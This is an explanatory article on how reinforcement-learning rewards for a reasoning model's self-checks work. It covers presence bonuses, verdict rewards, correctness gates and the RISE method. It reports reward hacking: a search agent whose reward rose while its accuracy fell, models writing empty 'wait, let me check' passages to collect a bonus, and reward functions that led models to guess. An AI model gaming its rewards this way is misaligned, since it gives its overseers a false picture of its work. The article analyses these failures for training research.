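# Rewarding a reasoning model's self-checks for correct verdicts rather than for their presence

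## What a self-check is and what a reward can pay for

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Many such models then check the answer. Suppose someone asks one how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. It counts 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and adds them to get 41. Then it writes "let me verify", adds 25 and 16 again, and declares the answer correct. The right answer is 33, because eight of the numbers are multiples of both 4 and 6, and the model counted them twice. The check missed this mistake because it only repeated the addition.

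The text from "let me verify" onwards is a self-check, a passage in which a model examines an answer it has just given. The judgment at its end, here "correct", is the verdict. Developers who want better self-checks can reward them during training, but they have to decide what earns the reward. The passage above would earn a reward given for the mere presence of a check. It would not earn one for a true verdict, because the model called 41 correct when it is wrong, or one for repairing the answer, because the model started and ended with 41.

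### Training on a verifier's score

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. When the task has a known answer, as most competition mathematics does, an outcome verifier can score the attempts. This program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns, for example, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Outcome-only training rewards only a correct final answer and, sometimes, a correct format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rewards for accuracy and format. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider text it had already written. Phrases such as "wait" often mark where this happens.

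DeepSeek used an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, describe as a comparison within groups of sampled responses. For each question the model generates several complete responses, or rollouts, and each one receives a reward. Training then depends on the group advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

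rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, m is the mean reward of all rollouts for the same question, and s is their standard deviation. Training makes similar rollouts more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two rollouts out of eight are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

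Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage, which is positive when the solution is correct, even if the self-check at the end is empty. Outcome-only training will therefore reinforce some useless checks, but it can also produce useful ones. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded only accuracy and format. The model learned to try combinations and label each one, with "(not 28)" after a miss and "(this works)" after a hit. The labels earned no direct reward, but a false one would have ended the search too early or let it run past the solution. Switching off as few as three attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another, disabled the verification.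 CountDown makes checking unusually easy, though, because the target number is in the question.

### What each reward pays

An answer can be right or wrong, and the verdict on it can be "correct" or "incorrect", so there are four cases. The table shows the total reward in each, assuming that a right final answer always gets a reward of 1, the extra reward for checking is b (0.2, for instance), and the model keeps its answer after the check.

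| Answer and verdict | Outcome-only training | With a presence bonus | With a verdict reward | With a presence bonus behind a correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, called correct | 1 | 1 + b | 1 + b | 1 + b |
| Right, called incorrect | 1 | 1 + b | 1 | 1 + b |
| Wrong, called correct | 0 | b | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, called incorrect | 0 | b | b | 0 |

A presence bonus rewards a model for including checking words or steps, whatever they conclude; some schemes just search for keywords. A model earns a verdict reward only when its verdict matches the facts, as in RISE, a method in which a model grades its own solutions. A correctness gate rewards checking only when the final answer is correct. Without one, a model can collect the presence bonus on a wrong answer by adding a paragraph of checking.

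The gate's drawback appears in the bottom row. A model that gets a question wrong, checks its answer and correctly judges it wrong receives no reward, just as if it had approved the mistake. Putting a verdict reward behind the gate does not help, because only verdicts in the top row are then rewarded, and a model can collect all of that reward by saying "correct" every time. A gate does reward recognizing an error when the model goes on to fix it, because the final answer is then right. It gives no reward when the model detects that its answer is wrong but cannot find a better one.

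The group advantage sharpens these differences on hard questions. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, four contain a self-check, and two of those checks call the answer incorrect. Under outcome-only training, with or without a gate, every advantage is zero. With a presence bonus, the four rollouts that contain a check get +1 and the other four get −1, so training encourages checks even when they approve a wrong answer. With a verdict reward, the two rollouts whose checks call the answer incorrect get about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels b, so even a bonus much smaller than the reward for a right answer becomes the whole training signal on any question the model never solves.

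When the model may change its answer after the check, it can also be given a revision reward, which depends on how the answer's correctness changed between the first version and the final one. The simplest rule subtracts the first answer's score from the final answer's score. This gives +1 for going from wrong to right, −1 for going from right to wrong, and 0 for staying right or staying wrong. A model can therefore get a verdict reward without a revision reward, for example by rightly rejecting 41 and then settling on 37, which is also wrong. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that changes from right to wrong were prevalent when training a model of 32 billion parameters, and used the name "Oops Moment" for redundant reflection that alters a correct result.

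### Superficial self-reflection

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1-Zero, several groups repeated the training on small models and reported aha moments. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a blog post of 7 February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues asked whether the training had caused them. They gave 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, to base models, which have not yet had reinforcement learning. They sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures (settings for how random the output is) and searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They excluded "wait" because it does not always signal reflection. Every model family except Llama 3 already produced the phrases.

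Many of these passages achieved nothing. Liu and colleagues called them superficial self-reflections, writing that such "self-reflections do not necessarily lead to correct final answers". They describe four patterns: a check that confirms a right answer, one that corrects a wrong thought, one that introduces an error into a right answer, and repeated reconsideration that never reaches a valid answer. They call the last two superficial. The check in the opening example, which approves a wrong answer, fits their definition but isn't among the four patterns. Later authors have extended the term to include it, along with checks that only repeat earlier reasoning.

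Their count for one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, found most of the reflection phrases in responses with wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that often fails will use almost any phrase mostly in wrong responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) provided a better test by examining DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. The base model reflected a fair amount before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *SRPO* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same sort of count. It found that rechecking and similar patterns became more frequent during training, and took this as proof that the model had developed "self-verification" ability. A presence bonus would produce a rising count of phrases, which is compatible with every cell in the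 table.

### How often a self-check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked answers instead of phrases. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight open reasoning models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of competition mathematics. A separate language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and a program graded each candidate. The text between two consecutive candidates counted as one reflection. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning they left the answer unchanged. Corrective reflections, which turned a wrong answer into a right one, mostly made up less than 2%. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first candidate and the final answer, depending on the model, and the reflections took 17% to 48% of the tokens.

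The 2% is a share of all reflections, including those on answers that were already right and had nothing to correct. The accuracies that Kang and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how many wrong first answers end up right, net of right answers that became wrong. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, Qwen3-8B went from 92.2% to 97.4%, which recovers two thirds of its first errors. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a much harder American competition, it went from 67.9% to 70.8% and recovered about one error in eleven. The MATH-500 estimate is probably too high. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the extracted candidates, and an extractor that is wrong 6% of the time could account for a good part of an 8% error rate. The low AIME estimate is harder to attribute to extraction errors, and it comes from the kind of problem on which a working self-check would be most useful.

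Neither figure measures error recall, the share of wrong answers that a self-check marks as wrong, because a model may detect an error and fail to fix it.

The before-and-after comparisons in *First Try Matters* give little support to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning gradually makes superficial reflection effective. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the first answer became 7.7 points more accurate and reflections contributed a further 0.1; in a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3. Imitation was no better at teaching correction. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on worked solutions and varied the share that contained a wrong-to-right correction, from none to all. The chance that a right candidate answer followed a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend. If neither examples of correction nor a reward for the final answer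 does much to improve correction, there is a case for rewarding it directly.

Other models did worse. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, into seventeen kinds of step. The checks that R1 made after giving an answer repaired only five wrong answers, and all five repairs were to formatting. QwQ's checks repaired none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct itself, cut off the text after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to reflect more fully on what had caused the error and how to change strategy. The models got 43 of these right, so they could make many repairs that they did not make unprompted. But the researchers prompted only for answers already known to be wrong,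 and the prompt told the model that it had made an error, which a model checking itself has to find out on its own.

In a larger experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on MATH-500, adding a cue to reconsider the second time, whether the first answer was right or wrong. They compared 320,000 pairs of responses from many points in the model's training. Accuracy rose from 32.2% on the first pass to 40.6% on the second. The second pass fixed about 23% of the wrong answers (50,574) and spoiled about 23% of the right ones (23,500). A count of successful corrections alone would not show that the model was about as likely to overturn a right answer as to fix a wrong one.

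### Checks in the middle of the reasoning, and newer models

A model can also check an intermediate result before it has an answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied these checks in four open models: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Steps in which the model monitors or revises its own reasoning often made up a third of a rollout, and GPT-5, which labelled the steps, judged that 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the existing result. The models reflected most on MATH-500, whose problems are easier than AIME's, so the amount of checking did not match the need for it. Long and colleagues then cut token use by up to 20.3%, at about the same accuracy, by suppressing rechecks where similar ones had proved useless before.

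*ReasoningFlow* (2026) is more favourable to these local checks. It counts 19.1 of them per reasoning trace, against 6.1 checks of the whole answer, and finds that when a local check does correct a step, the corrected version is more likely to be right and more likely to contribute to a right final answer. The two findings are compatible. If one local check in ten corrects something, nineteen checks still produce about two corrections per solution, though this is a rough estimate because the two studies define a check differently. The poor results for checks made after the answer therefore don't apply to all checking, since some errors are corrected before the model reaches a first answer.

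D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found outright changes of strategy mid-reasoning in 6.31% of more than a million traces, and traces with such a shift were usually less accurate. In their headline result for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. Much of that gap came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved and on which it shifted most. In mathematics, accuracy was 14% with a shift and 33% without, and the gap shrank to about 8 points when they compared traces on the same problem. On crossword clues, traces with a shift were more accurate, but the difference was indistinguishable from noise after the same correction.

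Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models released in 2025 or earlier, partly because researchers need to see the unaltered reasoning. Two later measurements suggest that newer models may behave differently. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer open model, and found that self-monitoring steps were more common in its correct solutions than in its incorrect ones, unlike in the earlier models. This correlation doesn't show how many errors the monitoring prevented. The model's reasoning still seldom examined why an error had occurred.

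*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026) tested ten agents that carry out tasks at a computer's command line, a setting quite unlike a maths problem. The agents attempted verification after 99.5% of complete solutions, so rewarding the mere presence of a check would have had almost no room to increase how often they checked. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time on average, and about 90% of correct solutions passed without a false alarm. However, the checks still missed many faulty solutions. The agents repaired 49% of the faults they found on average, ranging from 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the strongest.

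## Bonuses for checking words and checking steps

A presence bonus is easy to build because a program can count words such as "wait" without judging whether the check that follows is any good. The best-documented example comes from *REA-RL* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to shorten the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model tends to keep checking after it has found the answer. *REA-RL* first added a length reward, which favours the shorter responses in each group. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model's responses shrank to under a third of their old length, but its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. It also nearly stopped reflecting, with the average gap between reflective words growing from about 105 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 814.

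To offset this, Deng and colleagues added a term that counts four words, "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", and treats a close cluster of them as one:

R = min(0, D / D₂₀ − 1)

D is the number of counted words divided by the number of tokens in the response. D₂₀ is the 20th percentile of that density in the training data, which was one counted word per 225 tokens. A response at or above D₂₀ gets 0, one with a counted word every 450 tokens gets −0.5, and one with none gets −1, which cancels the reward for a right answer. The term therefore rewards the presence of these words up to a low density, whether or not the answer is correct. Deng and colleagues skipped every question on which all the rollouts were wrong, because the word count could have become the main thing the model learned from there.

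The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. The length reward shown is a revised version, given only for correct answers.

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.4% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 102% |
| Accuracy and length | 77.4% | 51% |
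| Accuracy, length and checking words | 82.1% | 72% |

Across both versions of the length reward and two token limits, the word term raised accuracy by an average of 4.26 points and reduced the token savings by 23 points. The gain over training on accuracy alone is only 0.9 points in the table, though the model used far fewer tokens. The term mostly restored accuracy that the length reward had removed. The gains were also largest where the length reward had done the most damage. They were 6.7 points on GSM8K and 12.5 on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, but 0.4 on AIME, where the model had kept most of its reflective words under the length reward.

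It's unclear how much of this came from checking. On GSM8K the word term more than doubled response length, so the model was doing more work of every kind, and the ablation has no run that rewards a minimum length without counting words. When Deng and colleagues raised the threshold to one checking word per 157 tokens, using the original length reward, accuracy slipped from 81.6% to 81.0% and token use rose from 84% to 97%. They concluded that the term works by discouraging responses with no reflection, and that encouraging reflection without limit would not have the same effect.

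Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, penalized reflective words instead of rewarding them. They had noticed that wrong answers to AIME problems contained more of these words than right ones. Under their reward, a wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns less the more reflective words and tokens it contains. They trained the same distilled model on the same collection of problems, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points over the original model while responses became 35% shorter. A 1.5-billion-parameter version gained 5.8 points, and its responses became 53% shorter. The two projects used partly different tests, and both combined the word count with a reward or penalty for length, so comparing them doesn't show whether a bonus or a penalty works better. But if accuracy can rise with either one, the number of reflective words probably isn't what matters.

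### A reflection reward with a borrowed baseline

Wang (2025), in *GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewarded reflection for its own sake, with no length reward to offset. The total reward is a weighted sum of accuracy, format and reflection. The reflection part is based on four behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the goal). The paper gives no rule for detecting or scoring these behaviours and no values for the weights. At most two of the four involve checking, and the reward as described does not depend on whether a check reached the right verdict.

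With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 58.6% to 73.8% on MATH-500. That 15.2-point gain includes the effects of the accuracy and format rewards, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reflection reward alone. In an ablation, Wang attributes 4.4 points to the reflection reward. But the comparison figure, 69.4%, is a published result from Open R1, a separate project to reproduce DeepSeek's training. Wang did not run the same training without the reflection reward, so other differences between the two projects could account for some or all of the gap.

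Another experiment on the same base model suggests that the reflection reward may have added little. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards alone, and it reached 76.0% on MATH-500. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached about 74%, compared with Wang's 54.6%. Their evaluation differed enough from Wang's that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored only 16.9%, so the final scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model evidently doesn't need a reflection reward to reach scores this high.

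Wang's other runs are less encouraging. When training started from a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, the same three rewards lowered its MATH-500 score from 66.2% to 57.6%. Wang attributes this to the small dataset used for reinforcement learning and its mismatch with the fine-tuning data. Wang also treats the steady rise of the reflection reward during training as a sign that the reward was essential, but any score would be expected to rise when a model is optimised for it, and it can rise while accuracy gets worse.

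### Higher reward, lower accuracy

The clearest record of that happening concerns a search agent whose reward had the same structure, though it did not involve self-checks. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. The reward had five terms. It added F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's words match the reference answer, and a bonus for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appear in the passages the agent retrieved. It subtracted penalties for the number of tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. The agent could earn the grounding bonus and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

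At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and 88% of its answers were grounded, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1302, with responses running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1416.

The log records about one query per question at step 1000, and the reward penalised extra queries, so Verma's description of an agent that searches a lot to look diligent doesn't fit very well. The agent seems more likely to be searching once and copying its answer from whatever passage it retrieves. That would earn the grounding bonus even when the passage is about the wrong thing.

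Verma's remedy was a gradual correctness gate:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B

B is the sum of the four behavioural terms, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier on B is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-matching one and 0.73 for a perfect one. A completely wrong answer is no longer rewarded for being grounded, but it is no longer penalised for bad behaviour either, so a wrong answer after ten repeated queries now gets the same score as a wrong answer after one.

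Verma reports that the gate ended the reward hacking, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a later ablation, a run without the gate performed worse and declined but did not collapse, so Verma concludes that gating improves the quality of training but isn't what prevents collapse. Verma gives no accuracy figures for that comparison. The best gated agent, which also used a separate method for stabilising training, scored 30.8% in one large evaluation and 23.1% in another, and Verma has not been able to explain the difference. The ungated agent's early score of 26.8% falls between the two.

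With the behavioural terms removed, an agent rewarded only for F1 made many pointless tool calls, and its training collapsed by about step 600. Verma also warns that a gate can't shape behaviour on tasks where the agent almost never gets an answer right, because the gate then rarely opens.

### Three lines of reasoning

An ungated bonus doesn't always end this badly. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions and tried each one for 500 training steps on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside fixed rewards for format and accuracy. The winning function gives +3.0 for three or more lines of reasoning, +2.0 for two, +1.0 for one and −1.0 for none, whatever the lines contain. The fixed accuracy reward also gives +3.0 for an exactly right answer, and −1.5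 for a wrong one. The model trained with the line bonus got 64.9% of GSM8K questions right, against 43.8% for a model trained on the fixed rewards alone.

A bonus like this can encourage padding, so Ahmadi and colleagues audited the trained model's answers to all 1,319 test questions. The model wrote an average of 6.13 lines per answer, about twice what it needed for the full bonus. Right answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). They argue that if the model had been padding with empty lines, right and wrong answers would have looked alike or the pattern would have been reversed. They conclude that the evidence does not support the simplest padding hypothesis.

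That conclusion is sound but narrow. The reward function discards blank lines before it counts, so adding them could not have increased the reward. The model could have padded with short sentences such as "Let me work this out", and the audit would have missed this as long as the right answers also contained more real working. There is no line count for the model before training or for the one trained without the bonus, so we can't tell whether the bonus changed the number of lines. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the audit "does not rule out subtler hacks" and that it applies only to this model and this amount of training. A longer run might have turned out differently; Verma's agent was still doing well at step 500.

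The 21-point gain is also probably overstated. Ahmadi and colleagues chose the winner out of 50 by its score on the same test questions, which favours lucky runs. Formatting may account for part of the gain. Another of their models, trained with a combination of three discovered rewards, scored 9.2 points higher when they accepted answers outside the required tags, and they don't report the same figure for the baseline.

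Three of the 50 candidate rewards left the model with accuracy below 10%. One gave +3 for reasoning between 100 and 400 characters long and −1 otherwise, which cut off reasoning on hard problems halfway, and accuracy fell to 9.4%. Another penalised any reasoning that contained the right answer, so the model learned to avoid writing it and then guessed, getting 5.5%. The third gave a bonus only for right answers, and the largest bonus went to those with at most 30 words of reasoning. The model learned to write almost nothing and name an arbitrary number, getting 3.0%. It was then so rarely right that it hardly ever earned the bonus. Ahmadi and colleagues blame all three failures on penalties that applied whether or not the answer was right, but the third reward's bonus did depend on correctness.

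### Why a presence bonus stops teaching

The group advantage explains both why a presence bonus works quickly and why it then stops working. Let cᵢ be 1 if rollout i has the right answer and 0 if not, let pᵢ be 1 if it contains a check and 0 if not, and let b be the bonus. The reward is

rᵢ = cᵢ + b · pᵢ

Suppose that two of eight rollouts are right, that one of the two contains a check, and that three of the six wrong ones do. With b = 0.2, the mean reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.44. The advantages are:

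| Rollout | With a check | Without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.91 | +1.46 |
| Wrong answer | −0.34 | −0.79 |

A check raises the advantage by about 0.45, which is b divided by the standard deviation, whether the answer is right or wrong. In the example of the multiples of 4 and 6, the model could write "Wait, let me check. Yes, 41" in about a dozen tokens, or it could list the multiples and discover that it had counted some of them twice. Both count as checks, so both earn the same bonus. If the reward also favors shorter responses, the empty check earns more in total unless the longer one corrects the answer. Training can only reinforce what the model already writes from time to time, so it will most likely reinforce whichever stock phrase the model already uses.

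As training continues, more and more rollouts contain a check. Once they all do, every pᵢ is 1, and the mean reward becomes the average of the cᵢ plus b. The advantage is then

Aᵢ = ((cᵢ + b) − (c̄ + b)) / s = (cᵢ − c̄) / s

where c̄ is the share of rollouts with the right answer. The bonus has cancelled out. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change their standard deviation either, so the advantages are exactly those of outcome-only training. Making b ten times larger would change nothing. From this point on, the bonus can't teach the model to check more carefully, because it gives a careful check and an empty one the same amount.

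The bonus's remaining effect is to keep the model from dropping the habit of checking. If all eight answers are right and seven contain a check, the one without gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so the model soon learns to include the checking phrase again.

Both bonuses with published distributions seem to have reached this stage. After training with Deng and colleagues' word term, the model wrote a counted word every 110 tokens on average, about twice the density at which the penalty disappears. In Ahmadi and colleagues' audit, at least nine in ten answers had three or more lines, enough for the full +3.0. The format term in SVR, a method in which the model's verdict decides whether it tries again, also rewards presence and has the same limit.

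An uncapped bonus, such as a fixed reward for every "wait", would keep training the model to write the word more often, because rollouts would still differ in how many times they contain it. A verdict reward can also become constant, but only when the verdicts on a question are all correct or all wrong.

### What "wait" indicates

Counting checking words such as "wait" would be more useful if they reliably marked checks that mattered. Kou and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. For each problem, they prepared two beginnings of a solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error inserted, and let the model continue from each. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1% of the beginnings with an error and 19.9% of those without. After reinforcement learning,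 the rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%.

So "wait" does carry information about errors, and training made it more informative in this model. It is still a weak signal when errors are rare. If one step in ten contains an error, these rates imply that only about a quarter of the "waits" follow an error. The test also covers only inserted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to notice than a misread question or the double counting in the opening example.

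The absence of "wait" is even less informative. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that didn't use the word. The models' accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of them "wait" stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not replace it. The word usually comes from training data. In OLMo-3, it was almost absent after the first stage of training and reached about four occurrences per thousand tokens after a later stage that included reasoning traces. Thirteen of 14 models fine-tuned on such traces began using the word after starting from base models that didn't. Deng and colleagues' model had already been fine-tuned on such traces, so their bonus preserved a habit the model had copied.

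In one experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 solutions full of the word "wait" so that it would use the word, and then trained it on outcome rewards. During the reward training, the word went from 7.5 occurrences per thousand tokens to none in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many responses had been hitting the length limit, which could have favoured shorter text without "wait", but the word also nearly disappeared in a second run with a much higher limit. The word was evidently unnecessary for this model, yet a bonus for its presence would have kept it in place. Kou and colleagues measured only vocabulary, so the model may still have checked its work in other words.

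A developer could use another language model to identify real revisions instead of counting words, but such judges can be unreliable. Kou and colleagues compared two of them with human experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The experts found that the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge's labels showed a similar rise, from 1.5% to 12.9%, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. A reward based on the second judge would have rewarded revisions that the experts did not see.

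None of the models in these tests had been rewarded simply for writing "wait". A model that falls short of a required number of checking words can increase its reward by writing "wait" after a correct step. That would raise its rate of false alarms without helping it catch more errors.

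## The RISE method, in which a model marks its own solutions

The outcome verifier that scores a model's answers can also score its verdicts on them, so a verdict reward needs no new labels and no second judge. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a training method called RISE (Reinforcing Reasoning with Self-Verification). The method came from researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and was presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It targets the superficial self-reflection that a different Liu and colleagues had described earlier that year. The check that RISE rewards takes place in a separate prompt, where the model is given its finished solution and marks it.

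### One training step

Each step begins with 1,024 mathematics problems. The model writes eight solutions to each, and the outcome verifier looks for a final answer in a box, a formatting command that makes the answer easy to find. It then scores the solution:

| Solution | Score |
|---|---|
| Boxed answer, right | 1 |
| Boxed answer, wrong | −0.5 |
| No boxed answer | −1 |

RISE then takes 128 of the 8,192 solutions and puts each one into a marking prompt. The prompt contains the problem, the solution and the three scoring rules, but not the reference answer. The model is told to write a short analysis followed by a boxed score, and it marks each solution eight times. The verifier compares each marking's score with the solution's true score. A marking earns 1 if the scores match, −0.5 if they differ, and −1 if it has no boxed score.

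Suppose the model has answered 41 to the question about multiples of 4 and 6. The true score of that solution is −0.5. If the model repeats the addition when marking the solution and gives it a score of 1, its reward for the marking is −0.5. If it gives the solution −0.5, its reward is 1. The analysis itself is not rewarded, so the model gets the same reward for rejecting 41 for a mistaken reason as for noticing the double counting.

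Finally, RISE updates the model on the solutions and the markings together. The reward for a marking doesn't count towards the solution being marked, which removes one incentive for the model to write answers that are easy to reject.

For the update, Liu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO doesn't compare a response with others in its group. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward from the text so far, and with the settings used here the advantage of each token is

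Aₜ = r − V(sₜ)

where r is the reward the response finally earns and V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction at that point in the text. If the model's markings match the true score four times in five and the rest give a different score, a well-trained critic predicts about 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7. A matching marking then gets about +0.3 and a mismatch about −1.2. Unlike a group advantage, this doesn't automatically become zero when all eight responses earn the same reward.

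Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,523 problems from the three hardest of MATH's five levels. Each model went through the problems twelve times, which took 96 steps. For comparison, they gave the same base models outcome-only training with the same settings and no markings. In their conference slides, they later reported the same pattern for models from the newer Qwen3 family.

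Marking its own solutions adds only one eighth to the number of responses the model writes in training. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) puts the solution and the verdict into a single response and needed 51% to 71% of RISE's training time. Most of that saving probably comes from using GRPO, which has no critic to train, rather than from writing fewer responses.

### Much better verdicts, almost the same answers

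Liu and colleagues tested the models on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier American competition), Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, sampling eight responses per problem. A verdict counted as right only if the model's score matched the verifier's exactly. The averages in the table weight the five sets equally.

| Model size | Right answers, outcome-only | Right answers, RISE | Right verdicts, outcome-only | Right verdicts, RISE |
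|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

The three models' gains in answer accuracy are small, at 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 points, and nearly all of them come from AMC 2023, where the models gained 1.6, 5.0 and 4.6 points. That set has only 40 problems, so a gain of five points means two more problems solved. Across the other four sets, the average gain is at most 0.3 points for any model. RISE did not make the models worse at answering, even though part of the training went to another task, but these results don't show that it made them much better.

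The gains in verdict accuracy look much larger, with the smallest model's accuracy nearly tripling. To tell whether this reflects a new ability to recognize mistakes, we need to know what a model could score without examining the solutions.

### What a constant verdict would score

The constant-verdict baseline is the verdict accuracy of a model that always says "correct" or always says "incorrect". If a model gets 24% of its answers right, always saying "correct" gives a verdict accuracy of 24%, and always saying "incorrect" gives up to 76%. Liu and colleagues don't report this baseline, but readers can calculate it from their answer accuracies.

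The outcome-only models nearly always say "correct". Always saying it would have made 24.0%, 32.5% and 41.7% of their verdicts right, and the models got 26.8%, 35.8% and 46.6% right. On AIME, the smallest model got 2.1% of its answers and 5.0% of its verdicts right, so it gave the exact right score to at most about one in twenty of its wrong solutions. These models had learned to solve more problems without learning to recognize when their solutions were wrong. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that better answering does not bring a corresponding improvement in self-verification.

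For the RISE models, the more demanding baseline is always saying "incorrect", which would average at most 75.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 66.5% for the 3-billion one and 57.1% for the 7-billion one. The smallest model scored 74.5%, slightly below what it could have scored by rejecting everything, so a switch from approving everything to rejecting everything could have produced about the same headline gain. The 3-billion-parameter model beats the baseline by at least 7.8 points and the 7-billion-parameter model by at least 12.1. The evidence of learning is therefore strongest for the 7-billion-parameter model, even though its verdict accuracy is the lowest of the three.

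The same effect distorts comparisons with other models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a verdict accuracy of 57.8% on its own solutions, well below the smallest RISE model's 74.5%. But GPT-4o got 48.0% of its answers right, so always saying "incorrect" would have scored at most 52.0%. A weaker solver can more easily reach a high verdict accuracy because its answers are more predictably wrong. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model built to score solutions, judge the RISE models' solutions. The RISE models judged them more accurately, but that comparison also omits the score from always giving the same verdict.

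### Why the baseline figures are upper limits

The marking prompt has two scores for a failed solution, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for a missing box. A model that always wrote −0.5 would match the first kind and miss the second. If u is the share of solutions without a boxed answer and a the share of right ones, the constant verdict −0.5 scores

1 − a − u

and the figures above assume that u is zero. Liu and colleagues don't report u. It is probably small in the trained models, because training gave a missing box the lowest score and few responses ran into the length limit. If it were 3%, the baseline for the smallest model would fall from 75.6% to 72.6%, and RISE would be about two points ahead instead of one behind.

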